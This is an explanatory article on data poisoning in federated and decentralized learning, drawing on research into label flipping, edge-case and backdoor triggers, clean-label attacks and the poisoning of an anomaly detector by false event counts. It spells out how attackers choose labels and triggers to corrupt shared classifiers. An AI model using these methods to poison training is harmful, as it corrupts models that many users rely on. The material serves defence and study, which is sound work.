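# Data poisoning in distributed and federated learning: types of poisoned sample and the effect of network structure

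## How do many machines train one classifier, and where can bad data enter?

Data poisoning is the corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. In distributed learning, many machines train one model together, each on examples that the others never receive, and corrupted examples at a few machines can damage the model that all of them use. Two arrangements are common. In federated learning, a central server repeatedly collects and averages the models that participants train. In decentralized learning, there is no server, and each participant exchanges models directly with the few others it is linked to. A participant, also called a node, may be a phone, a hospital, a bank or a sensor. Systems already in use include next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition in Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank, according to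 *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021).

The models in question are mostly classifiers. A classifier takes an input, say an image of a handwritten digit, and returns one label from a fixed list, here 0 to 9. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers $w$. Training needs samples, which are pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and its label, and a loss $\ell(x, y; w)$, which measures how badly the classifier does on one sample. The loss is close to zero when the classifier gives label $y$ a high probability and large when it favours another label. The gradient $\nabla \ell$ is the direction in which a change of parameters raises the loss fastest, so training takes a small step the opposite way,

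$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla \ell(x, y; w),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and repeats this many thousands of times, usually averaging the gradient over a small batch of samples. Note that no term in the formula depends on whether $y$ is true. If an image of a 7 carries the label 1, the step makes the classifier a little more likely to answer 1 for images like it.

### One round with a server

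The standard procedure for federated learning is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced with phones in mind. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the nodes and sends each of them the current model. Every selected node starts from that model and runs gradient steps on its own samples, perhaps going through them several times. It then returns the resulting parameters, and the server averages what it has received:

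$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \, w_{t+1}^k .$$

Here $w_{t+1}^k$ is the model from node $k$, $n_k$ is the number of samples at that node, and $n$ is the total number of samples across the participating nodes. A node with 600 samples therefore has twice the weight in the average of a node with 300. The average becomes the new global model, and the next round begins. The samples never leave their nodes.

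If each node takes exactly one gradient step on all its data, the averaged model is the same one that a single gradient step on all the nodes' pooled data would produce. A bad sample at one node therefore has the same effect as it would in a central training set, and *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) treats the two situations as functionally the same. If the nodes take several local steps, the two models are only approximately equal, because each node's later steps start from a model that has already moved toward its own data.

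Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks can produce a poor model if the networks started from different parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on separate sets of 600 images. When the two started from different random parameters, their average was a very poor classifier. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either classifier. Federated averaging always meets this second condition, because every round restarts the selected nodes from a common model.

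Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deployment. Cross-device systems have thousands to billions of phones or watches, of which only a small fraction takes part in any round. Cross-silo systems have at most about a hundred large organisations, all of which take part in every round.

### One round without a server

A server must exchange models with every node, which makes it a bottleneck on a slow network. In *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied training in which each node exchanges models only with its neighbours. The busiest node then handles as many models as it has neighbours, however large the network grows. On networks with low bandwidth or long delays, their decentralized method ran up to ten times faster than the centralized ones.

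The usual name for the procedure is decentralized gradient descent. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, split a round into a local update, an exchange and an aggregation. Node $i$ first takes a gradient step on its own data, moving from $x_i$ to

$$x_i' = x_i - \gamma \, \nabla f_i(x_i),$$

where $f_i$ is the average loss over the node's own samples and $\gamma$ is the step size. It sends $x_i'$ to its neighbours and receives theirs. Then it replaces its model by a weighted average of its own and the ones it has received:

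$$x_i \leftarrow \sum_j w_{ij} \, x_j' .$$

Lian and colleagues average first and then apply the gradient, but they note that the order does not affect their analysis. Each node has its own model, so there is never a single global model. Averaging brings the models closer together, while the gradient steps, which differ from node to node, keep moving them slightly apart.

The network can be described as a graph, which is a set of nodes and a set of edges. An edge between two nodes means that they can exchange models. Two nodes joined by an edge are neighbours, and the degree of a node is its number of neighbours, not counting itself. A graph is connected if a path of edges leads from any node to any other. If the graph were not connected, its separate parts would train separate classifiers.

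The weights $w_{ij}$ form the mixing matrix, a table with one row and one column per node. An entry $w_{ij}$ is zero when $i$ and $j$ are different nodes with no edge between them. Otherwise, Lian and colleagues interpret it as how much node $j$ can affect node $i$. Most of the theory requires the matrix to be doubly stochastic, which means that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to 1. The row condition makes each node's new model a proper average. The column condition, which is more interesting for poisoning, gives every node's model the same total weight across the network, so averaging does not change the mean of all the models. *Design and Analysis of Distributed Averaging with Quantized Communication* (2014) notes this for single numbers in place of models.

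### The Metropolis rule on three nodes

How can nodes agree on such weights when none of them has a map of the network? The common answer is the Metropolis rule, which Xiao, Boyd and Lall, in *Distributed Average Consensus with Time-Varying Metropolis Weights*, adapted in 2006 from a sampling algorithm in statistics. For two neighbours $i$ and $j$ with degrees $d_i$ and $d_j$,

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \max(d_i, d_j)},$$

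and each node keeps for itself whatever weight remains, $w_{ii} = 1 - \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}$. Each node counts its neighbours, sends them the number, and can then compute its whole row. The rule is symmetric in $i$ and $j$, so once the rows sum to 1 the columns do too.

Take three nodes in a line, A–B–C. The ends have degree 1 and the middle has degree 2. Both edges get the weight $1/(1+2) = 1/3$, which leaves 2/3 for each end to keep and 1/3 for the middle:

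$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \\ 0 & 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The middle node averages all three models equally. Each end node averages its own model with the middle node's, giving its own a weight of two thirds and the middle node's a weight of one third.

Suppose the machines only average, with no gradient steps, and each model is a single number, starting at 9 for A and 0 for B and C. The values are 6, 3, 0 after one round, 5, 3, 1 after two, and roughly 4.3, 3, 1.7 after three. They always sum to 9 and approach their average, 3, with the gap between A and C shrinking by a third each round. Xiao and colleagues prove that the values converge to the average on any connected graph, and even on networks whose links come and go, provided the links that keep recurring together connect all the nodes.

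A more obvious rule would have each node take a plain average of its own value and its neighbours' values, so that A uses half of its own value and half of B's. The values still converge, but not to the average of the starting values. On the line, B's starting value ends up with a weight of 3/7 and each end's with 2/7, because B has more neighbours. The 9 at A would therefore lead to about 2.6, and a 9 at B to about 3.9. This matters in practice because not everyone uses doubly stochastic weights. Sabella, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *The Built-In Robustness of Decentralized Federated Averaging to Bad Data*, weight each model by the size of the dataset it was trained on, as federated averaging does. When all the datasets are the same size, their rule reduces to this plain neighbourhood average.

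On the line, a change at A reaches B after one exchange and C after two. On a ring of 50 nodes, it takes 25 exchanges to reach the far side. A server removes these distances. The network is then a star in which, as Sabella and colleagues put it, each node has a single neighbour, the server. The server averages the models it receives and sends the result to every node selected for the next round, so each node is effectively one step from every other. A fully connected network without a server behaves the same way. With $n$ nodes, every degree is $n-1$ and every Metropolis weight is $1/n$, so one exchange gives all the nodes the exact average. A node's position can therefore matter only in a network without a server where some nodes lack a direct link.

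### What the attacker controls

Operators can encrypt stored data and models in transit, but a machine has to decrypt them to compute with them. Wei and Liu (2024), in *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems*, use this to identify three points in a federated round where an attacker can interfere. The attacker can tamper with a node's samples before or during local training, with the trained model before the node encrypts it for sending, or with the models at the server after the server decrypts them. In decentralized learning, every node does its own averaging, so an attacker can tamper with decrypted models at any node, and this affects that node's model first.

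Data poisoning is tampering with training samples. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines it as control over a subset of the training data, whether the attacker inserts samples or modifies existing ones. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model and its parameters. Under data poisoning, the node still follows the training procedure correctly, but it computes its gradient steps on bad data and sends the resulting model. Peng and colleagues give the example of social-media users who, without breaking into any system, deliberately mark harmful posts as safe while a network of devices trains a content filter.

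A node under data poisoning can therefore send only lists of numbers that gradient descent can produce from some set of samples, while a node under model poisoning can send any list. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\max(x, y)$, whose gradient in $x$ is either 0 or 1. No choice of samples can make it 50, but an attacker who edits the update can write 50. A model poisoner can thus achieve everything a data poisoner can, but not vice versa.

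Data poisoning is weaker than model poisoning but easier to carry out, so it may reach more nodes. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that in a large phone-based system an attacker could realistically poison the data of up to about 0.1% of the nodes, but take over the training software of only about 0.01%. These figures are informed guesses based on surveys and discussions with practitioners, not counts of real attacks (two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs such a system). At those levels, with plain averaging and no defence, data poisoning lowered accuracy on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, from 83.4% to 81.4%, while model poisoning lowered it to 73.4% with a tenth as many nodes. Many designers of robust aggregators, which are averaging rules that discard or limit outlying models, had model poisoning in mind.

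Bad data can also arise without an attacker. Sabella and colleagues mention sensor noise and faulty data augmentation (automatically producing extra training samples from existing ones) as causes. The averaging treats the result the same way whatever the cause.

An attack may be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack lowers the classifier's accuracy on inputs of every kind. A targeted attack makes it fail on particular inputs or classes, for instance by passing one sort of harmful post as safe. Overall accuracy is a reasonable measure of untargeted attacks but a poor one of targeted attacks, which may leave the rest of the classifier's behaviour almost intact. Shejwalkar and colleagues doubt that untargeted attacks are easy to notice, because an operator whose model reaches 80% usually has no reference model to show that clean data would have given 85%.

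### Why nobody can inspect another node's samples

In distributed learning, an engineer who suspects bad labels can't open the dataset and look, as they could in an ordinary data centre, because the method is designed to keep the samples private or to avoid moving them. McMahan and colleagues suggest that nodes could also send their updates through an anonymising network, since the averaging doesn't depend on who sent what. In their digit experiments, the server received about 1.66 million parameters from each node, with no readable record of which label went with which image. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct traces of private data from an update, which Wei and Liu cover as gradient leakage, but an operator who did this routinely would undo the privacy that the nodes had joined for. The owner of the data can check it, and Shejwalkar and colleagues expect banks and hospitals to do so, but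 this helps little if the owner is the attacker.

In decentralized learning, each node receives only its neighbours' models, and no central party compares them all. A node can therefore only compare the models it receives and treat the unusual ones as suspect. How well this works depends on how similar the honest nodes (those with intact data) are to one another.

If someone shuffled all the samples and dealt them out at random, every node would hold a small copy of the whole. The data would be independent and identically distributed, or IID, and honest nodes would compute nearly the same gradients, apart from chance. Real data are rarely like this. A phone holds one person's messages and a hospital holds its own patients, so the honest gradients point in different directions, and the name for the extent of the difference is heterogeneity. Peng and colleagues measure it by a number $\xi$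 such that, for every honest node $i$ and all parameters $x$,

$$\|\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f(x)\| \le \xi,$$

where $f$ is the average loss over the honest nodes. With identical distributions (and enough samples at each node) $\xi$ is close to zero.

Heterogeneity slows training even when all the data are good. McMahan and colleagues divided the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, among 100 nodes, once after shuffling them and once after sorting them by digit. They cut the sorted images into 200 blocks and gave each node two, so most nodes had examples of only two digits. With the same settings, a neural network took 20 rounds of training on the shuffled data to reach 99% accuracy, and 229 on the sorted data.

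Poisoned nodes can be hard to detect because an honest node with unusual data can look like a poisoned one. Peng and colleagues use an extreme division of the data, in which each of ten nodes holds a single digit. The honest node that holds only 4s trains toward classifying every input as a 4, so its model differs sharply from its neighbours' even though all its labels are correct. A poisoned node that holds 4s labelled as 5s trains toward classifying every input as a 5, as does the honest node that holds the 5s.

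## What counts as a poisoned training sample?

The intended use of a classifier fixes which inputs it will meet and which labels are right for them. A probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over pairs $(x, y)$ can hold both facts, since it splits into two factors:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

The first factor gives how common the input $x$ is, and the second gives which label it should have. A training sample is a stored pair of input and label, so we can compare it with $\mathcal{D}$ on both counts. As a first definition, a sample is poisoned if an input like this would not turn up in the intended use, or would not have this label.

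### Four kinds of poisoned sample

If an attacker changes the label on an MNIST image of a 7 from 7 to 1, the sample has an ordinary image with the wrong label. NIST uses the term "label flipping" for attacks in which the adversary can change only the training labels.

The attacker can instead alter the image and leave the label alone. *FedNIA* (2025), which proposes a defence for federated learning, calls this sample poisoning. A stored pair $(x, y)$ becomes $(x + \delta, y)$, where the change $\delta$ is nonzero for only a share $\gamma$ of the samples. In the targeted version, only samples of one chosen class are changed. The label is still correct as long as the image still shows a 7, but the sample can do harm anyway. An early attack on spam filters, which NIST describes, padded real spam, correctly labelled "spam", with long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter then blocked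 more legitimate mail.

Out-of-distribution samples have inputs that would be rare or absent in the intended use. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) took handwritten 7s from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records and labelled them 1. They call a set of samples *p*-edge-case if every input $x$ in it has probability $P(x) \le p$, where $p$ is small, whatever the labels. They exclude $p = 0` because inputs that never occur are easier to detect than rare ones. A photograph of a shoe in a digit dataset, for example, would be excluded, and no digit would be a correct label for it.

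Finally, the attacker can add a mark to the image and choose its label. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) used a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the bottom right corner and changed the label of every marked image to class 0. The attacker wants the model to learn a backdoor, a rule that gives the chosen label to any input with the mark. The Swedish 7s also create a backdoor, but its rule applies to a rare group of inputs and needs no mark.

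| Kind of sample | Example | What the attacker must control | What an inspector could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | MNIST 7 stored as 1 | Training labels | Image and label disagree; the images alone look normal |
| Altered input, original label | 7 with added noise, stored as 7 | Training inputs | The noise, if it is strong enough to see |
| Out-of-distribution input | Swedish 7 stored as 1 | Training inputs, and labels if they are to be wrong | Unfamiliar handwriting; the wrong label, if the inspector can read the digit |
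| Marked input | 7 with a white square, stored as 0 | Training inputs and labels, and later the inputs to the finished classifier | The same square on images of many digits, all with the label 0 |

According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones that require control of both training and test data, because someone has to put the mark on the inputs that the finished classifier receives. The white square requires this control, but the Swedish 7s do not, since anyone who writes in that style supplies the trigger unknowingly. Some attackers have less control and cannot set labels. In NIST's malware detection example, an attacker can submit files to a shared collection, but antivirus software then labels them.

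The last column of the table assumes that the inspector can open the dataset, but in distributed learning usually only the node's owner can. Even the owner may have to find a very small mark. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) cites an experiment in which changing a single pixel was enough for a backdoor. Checking accuracy alone reveals less, because the classifier does well on both the corrupted training set and clean test data.

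### Three hard cases

An annotator who labels a 7 as a 1 by mistake produces the same image-label pair as an attacker who does it on purpose. Under the first definition, both samples are poisoned. Mistakes and attacks can be told apart only across many samples, because an annotator's mistakes will probably be spread across the digits or concentrated on badly written ones, while an attacker may relabel every clear 7.

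The definition works less well for honest nodes with unusual data. Wang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, evenly and at random among 90 nodes. One honest node also had 588 photographs of WOW Airlines aircraft, correctly labelled "airplane". The attacker had photographs of Southwest Airlines aircraft labelled "truck". CIFAR-10 contains no pictures of either airline's planes. The server used Krum, a robust aggregator that keeps the model closest to the others. Krum rejected both the attacker's model and the honest node's, and the resulting classifier recognised WOW planes poorly. In a related run, ten honest nodes and the attacker all held Southwest images, and Krum never selected a model from any of the eleven.

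If $\mathcal{D}$ means the bulk of the training data, the WOW photographs count as poisoned under the first definition, even though a classifier for aircraft ought to recognise them. $\mathcal{D}$ should therefore describe the intended use, which can include rare inputs. But nobody has a full specification of $\mathcal{D}$, so the bulk of the training data is usually used as a substitute.

The definition also misses some samples. In a clean-label attack, every sample that the attacker adds has its correct label. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the correct label is always "negative". The learner isn't given this rule, and it labels as "positive" the longest interval that contains no training point labelled "negative".

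Suppose the training points are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The longest gap runs from 0.5 to 0.9, so the learner wrongly labels that interval positive. An attacker who wants a mistake at 0.4 adds points at 0.15, 0.65 and 0.75, all correctly labelled negative. These break up the longer gaps, so the longest is now from 0.3 to 0.5, and the learner labels 0.4 positive. Each added point could easily have come from $\mathcal{D}$, and an inspector checking them one at a time would find nothing wrong. If the inputs are spread evenly, the attack lowers the overall error from 40% to 20%.

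The attack's success depends on the learner as well as the samples. For comparison, Blum and colleagues describe a learner that chooses the shortest interval containing all the positive points. If there are no positive points, it labels everything negative, however many true negatives the attacker adds. Their attacker can add any correctly labelled point, and *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) stresses that a clean-label input need not come from the same distribution as the other training inputs. A correct label therefore guarantees only that the label follows $P(y \mid x)$.

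### Should intent, deviation or effect decide?

Many definitions rely on intent. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the goal of poisoning as manipulating training data to compromise a model's performance or integrity. This definition is reasonable for a security team looking for a culprit, but it leaves out annotation mistakes and faulty sensor readings, which can do the same damage as an attacker's samples. It would also include the samples of an incompetent attacker who contributed only ordinary, correctly labelled images. In addition, a stored training input and its label contain no record of anyone's intent.

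Deviation from the distribution wrongly includes the WOW planes and wrongly omits the three points on the line, although it looks like a more objective criterion. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) give further cases in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. After training, adding a hat to a picture from another class pushed the classifier toward "cat". A cat in a hat is unusual but plausible, and "cat" is the correct label. They also found a trigger in the unmodified dataset. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could make the classifier answer "tennis ball".

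Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about how the clean data are distributed, a backdoor trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature, so no detector can separate the two in general, though one may succeed when its assumptions hold. They point out that the distribution of image datasets has hardly been formally described, which is a serious problem for any test that looks for deviations from the clean distribution.

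The remaining candidate is effect: a sample is poisoned if the classifier would be better without it. Khaddaj and colleagues measure something close to this. For a feature such as a red square, let $g(k)$ be the average output on examples with the square when the training set contains $k$ others like them. The strength of the feature is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k),$$

the change that one more such example makes. To estimate it, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed those labels to class 0, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the dataset. Nobody could do this in a federated system, where no one holds all the samples.

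The effect criterion wrongly includes the honest photographs of tennis balls, because they make a usable trigger possible. It misses a flipped label that has no measurable influence among thousands of correct ones. It also depends on which errors are counted. The attacker's three points on the line reduced overall error, so they would not count as poisoned by that measure.

I think a definition by origin classifies these cases best. A sample is poisoned if it is in the training set, or has its stored form, only because an attack, a mistake or a fault interfered with correct collection and labelling. This definition includes flipped labels, typing errors, cats with pasted hats and the attacker's three points, and it excludes the WOW planes and the tennis balls. Its weakness is that the origin is often unknown. Researchers know which samples are poisoned in their experiments because they corrupt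 the samples themselves, but the operator of a real system must infer the origin from deviation or effect, with the errors just described.

### Older models of bad data

Learning theory has several formal models of bad data, which differ in how much of the corruption is random. In random classification noise, the learner receives examples from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, but each label is flipped independently with some probability $\eta$. With two classes, $\eta$ must be below 1/2, since at 1/2 the labels carry no information. This model describes a tired annotator's mistakes reasonably well, but it is a poor model of an attacker. For example, about 6,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images are 7s. Randomly corrupting 5% of all the labels, or 3,000, changes about 300 of the 7s and spreads them over nine wrong digits. An attacker who chooses which 3,000 labels to change can relabel half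 of the 7s as 1s.

Random attribute noise is the corresponding model for altered inputs. Each bit of the input flips with its own probability, and the label stays the same. Again, the changes are not aimed at any particular outcome.

The malicious noise model is much harsher. With probability $1 - \beta$ the learner receives a correct example from $\mathcal{D}$. Otherwise it receives an arbitrary pair, possibly chosen by an adversary who knows the distribution, the correct labelling and the learner's progress. All four kinds of poisoned sample fit this model. However, the draws the adversary controls are random in this model, whereas a real attacker may be able to pick them.

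Letting the attacker choose which training examples to replace makes a large difference, even if the replacements must be correctly labelled. Blum and colleagues review a model called *p*-tampering, in which each training example independently has probability $p$ of falling under the attacker's control, and the attacker may replace it only with a correctly labelled one. Other researchers then let the attacker choose which examples to replace. With $m$ training examples, replacing roughly $\sqrt{m}$ of them (a thousand out of a million, ignoring logarithmic factors) can raise the chance of failure on one particular test input from small but non-negligible to almost 1.

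In statistics, the standard reference is Huber's contamination model, where each observation comes from the mixture

$$(1 - \varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon\,Q.$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of interest, $\varepsilon$ is the contaminated share, and $Q$ is an arbitrary distribution. An observation can be a labelled pair, so the model covers both wrong labels and strange inputs. It defines contamination by origin, and $Q$ may overlap with $P$, so an observation from $Q$ counts as contamination even if it looks normal. Khaddaj and colleagues describe a related setting in which an adversary chooses the contaminated observations directly. They observe that guarantees in this field often rest on strong assumptions about the good data, for instance that they are roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped), which cannot be claimed for photographs.

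These models all describe a single pool of data, but in distributed learning the poisoned samples are often concentrated at a few nodes. If 5 of 100 nodes with equal amounts of data hold only poisoned samples and the rest hold none, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 for the whole network, 1 at those five nodes and 0 at the other 95.

### Out of whose distribution?

The same concentration affects what "out of distribution" means. If node $i$ has $n_i$ samples from its own distribution $\mathcal{D}_i$, the network's distribution is the mixture $\sum_i (n_i/n)\,\mathcal{D}_i$, where $n$ is the total number of samples. A sample can be rare in a node's distribution but common in the network's, or the reverse.

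Whether a sample is an outlier depends on whether it is compared with the data on its own node or across the network, and a node's owner can make only the local comparison. For example, if half of a parish archive's images are Swedish 7s, they are ordinary in that archive. But if the archive joins 99 other nodes of equal size that have none, Swedish 7s make up only 0.5% of the network's data and are outliers there, even with correct labels. A sample can also be an outlier only locally. If ten nodes each hold a different digit, a 3 that turns up among the 4s is unusual on that node, although a tenth of the network's samples are 3s.

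Wang and colleagues compared images with a central dataset to judge how unusual they were. They ran images through a trained MNIST classifier, fitted a statistical model to the outputs of its second-to-last layer, and used that model to estimate how probable each image was. The Swedish digits scored far lower than the MNIST test images. In a federated system, how unusual an image is would depend on the other nodes' data. That data also affected the attack, which weakened when honest nodes also had the unusual images with correct labels.

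Researchers disagree on whether out-of-distribution data count as poisoning. Wei and Liu put them in a separate category, "irregular data", and treat them as a problem for the finished model rather than for training. This makes sense for a strange input that a user happens to submit, but it leaves no obvious place for the Swedish 7s, which an attacker put into the training set because they were rare.

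### F-Secure's detector: poison without labels

Mis-distributed data alone can poison an anomaly detector trained on unlabelled data. Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal (2020) studied such a detector in *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, in work for F-Secure, a Finnish security company. The detector looks for computer intrusions by tracking which programs start which others. For example, Microsoft Word seldom opens a command prompt, so when it does, a phishing attack is a likely cause. Each client computer counts every pair of parent and child program over 24 hours. A central aggregator adds up the counts and sends the totals back to all the clients.

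The detector uses the total to score every pair, and the score is low if both programs are common but the pair is rare. It then sets thresholds by rank, so that the 90% of events with the highest scores fall into category 1 (normal) and successively smaller shares at the bottom fall into more suspicious categories. In the experiment, 247 clients reported about 22.5 million events. The events had no labels to flip, so an attacker could only change how often they appeared to happen.

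The obvious attack is to report the desired pair more often, until it no longer looks rare. A subtler attack is to report many other rare pairs with even lower scores. These fill the bottom of the ranking and pull the thresholds down, so the desired pair ends up in a less suspicious category. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on a pair that had occurred only once in the whole network, the program fshoster32.exe starting the Chrome browser. Adding 9,047 false events spread over 616 other pairs lowered its category from 50 to 30. With a different target, 345,466 false events lowered the category from 40 to 10.

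The researchers edited the tables that a client sends, which resembles model poisoning. But someone could produce the same positive counts by starting the programs, so the attacks that used them also work as data poisoning. A third attack used negative counts, which no real activity could produce and an aggregator can simply reject.

Whether 9,047 extra events are suspicious depends on the client. They would be a tenth of the total for the average client, which reported about 91,000 events in a day, but less than 0.2% for one client that reported 5.6 million. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the scores of four clients and found the distributions "all completely different", so comparing clients with one another was of little use for finding the false events.

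A follow-up, *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021), tested a detector that learned from honest clients' tables to identify poisoned ones. The detector ran for three months on more than 40,000 tables a day and flagged about 40 a day, although no poisoning attack was under way. The researchers examined 20 clients that it had flagged repeatedly. Fifteen were doing legitimate but unusual things: five were servers running maintenance tasks, four ran rare software, three had only just joined, and three were installing or updating programs. Another showed nothing abnormal.

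The other four are harder to classify. One was a malfunctioning machine that kept starting the same process, one belonged to a user who was apparently analysing malware, and two were undergoing penetration tests, in which hired testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. No one was using these machines to corrupt the detector, and their tables accurately recorded what had happened. Patel still considers it right to discard their data, because it would have made the behaviour of real attacks look normal.

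## How do wrong labels and unusual inputs change what the classifier learns?

A training sample affects a classifier only through the gradient steps it causes. For softmax regression, one of the simplest classifiers, these steps have a short formula, and the last layer of most neural classifiers works the same way. Softmax regression has a list of weights $w_k$ for each class $k$, with one weight per pixel. It multiplies each pixel of the input $x$ by its weight, adds up the products to get a score $s_k = w_k \cdot x$, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

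$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}} .$$

The loss on a sample with label $y$ is $-\log p_y$, which equals $-s_y + \log \sum_l e^{s_l}$. When the score $s_k$ rises, the second term rises at the rate $p_k$. The first term falls at the rate 1 if $k$ is the label, and otherwise stays the same. Each score changes with its weights at the rate $x$, so the gradient for all the classes together is

$$\nabla \ell = (p - e_y)\,x^\top ,$$

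where $p$ is the list of probabilities and $e_y$ is a list with a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The factor $p - e_y$ is the error vector, the difference between the classifier's answer and the label.

### One wrong label

Suppose an attacker changes the label from $y$ to $y'$. The probabilities depend on the image and the weights but not on the label, so they cancel in the difference between the new gradient and the old one:

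$$(p - e_{y'})\,x^\top - (p - e_y)\,x^\top = (e_y - e_{y'})\,x^\top .$$

The vector $e_y - e_{y'}$ has a single 1, a single −1 and zeros elsewhere, so its length is $\sqrt{2}$. The gradient therefore changes by $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the input, $\|x\|$, however well the classifier is trained. An attacker who can only change labels cannot make this change larger.

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image of class 1 the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). With the correct label, the error vector is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), with a length of 0.37. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, so the score for class 1 rises and the other two fall. If an attacker relabels the image as class 3, the error vector becomes (0.7, 0.2, −0.9), with a length of 1.16. The training step is then about three times as long, and it lowers the score for class 1 while raising the score for class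 3.

The ratio grows as the classifier improves. At probabilities of (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), the correct label gives an error vector of length 0.012 and the wrong one gives a vector of length 1.40, more than a hundred times as long. One wrong label outweighs a hundred correct ones only temporarily, because the error vectors of the correct samples grow again as soon as the probability of class 1 drops. If a share $q$ of many copies of one image carry the label 3 and the rest carry the label 1, the average error vector is zero when the classifier gives class 3 the probability $q$ and class 1 the probability $1-q$. Training thus moves the probabilities toward the shares of the labels among similar inputs.

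The longest error vector comes from the least probable label. In the example, relabelling the image as class 2 would give a length of only 1.07. Two years before their work on decentralized networks, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, tested an attack of this kind, in which the poisoned node gives each sample the label that the current global model finds least likely. They also proved a limit for a whole node. If no input has negative entries, as is the case for pixel values, the gradient of a poisoned node in softmax regression differs from the average honest gradient by at most

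$$2\sqrt{K}\;\max_i \Big\| \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} x_{i,j} \Big\| ,$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $x_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th of the $J$ inputs at node $i$. With ten classes, that is 6.3 times the length of the average input at the node where this average is longest. The limit holds however many labels the attacker flips.

The heterogeneity $\xi$ of the honest nodes has an upper bound of the same form. Peng and colleagues gave each node a single MNIST digit and found that the two quantities were close. In that setting, a node with flipped labels was about as far from the average as an honest node could be.

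In a neural network, the last layer's gradient has the same form, with the previous layer's outputs in place of $x$. But those outputs depend on weights that are also changing, so the proof doesn't apply. Peng and colleagues measured the disturbance in a small network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It stayed bounded in both, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee the same for other networks.

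### An unusual input

Since the gradient contains $x$ as a factor, an input ten times as long can move the weights ten times as far in one step. The formula doesn't limit the length of an input, but the data format may. In images of handwritten digits, pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with a mean of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.31, the figures that Wang and colleagues used to standardise their images. A typical image of 28 × 28 pixels therefore has a length of about 9.4, and an entirely white one has a length of 28, so the length of an image can make the step at most about three times as large as for a typical image. A sensor reading or a sum of money may have no upper limit unless the software imposes one.

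Length has little effect when the error vector is close to zero. An unusual input with the correct label causes only a tiny step if the classifier already recognises it with confidence.

The formula also gives the effect of one sample on other inputs. After a step of size $\eta$ on the sample $(x, y)$, the scores for another input $z$ change by

$$\Delta s(z) = -\eta\,(p - e_y)\,(x \cdot z) .$$

The product $x \cdot z$ measures how much the two inputs overlap. Training on a mislabelled 7 mostly affects how the classifier handles images that overlap with it. Honest nodes have thousands of such images, and training on them always moves the classifier in the opposite direction. Training on an input that overlaps little with the honest data has little effect on ordinary images, but honest training changes the classifier's output for that input equally little.

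### Random flips and class-to-class flips

Wrong labels can cancel one another out. Take the random classification noise described earlier, now with $K$ classes, a flip probability of $q$ and an equal chance for each of the $K-1$ wrong labels. If an input correctly has label $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, then the corrupted data give it that label with probability

$$\tilde\pi_k = (1-q)\,\pi_k + \frac{q}{K-1}(1-\pi_k) = \frac{q}{K-1} + \Big(1 - \frac{qK}{K-1}\Big)\pi_k .$$

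In the corrupted data, each class's probability is the same constant plus the same multiple of its true probability. The multiple is positive as long as the fraction of wrong labels, $q$, is below $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. The most probable class therefore stays the most probable, and the best classifier for the corrupted data gives the same answers with less confidence. With ten classes, this holds until 90% of the labels are wrong. When 30% are wrong, a clear 7 is still labelled 7 in 70% of cases and as each of the other digits in about 3%.

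The result is different if the attacker relabels a share $q$ of the 7s as 1s. The label 1 gains what the label 7 loses:

$$\tilde\pi_1 = \pi_1 + q\,\pi_7, \qquad \tilde\pi_7 = (1-q)\,\pi_7 .$$

The best answer is now 1 for any image where $\pi_1 > (1-2q)\,\pi_7$. With $q = 0.3$, an image that is a 7 with probability 65% and a 1 with probability 35% has the label 1 in 54.5% of cases, so the classifier learns to call it a 1. It still learns to classify clear 7s correctly as long as the attacker relabels fewer than half of them.

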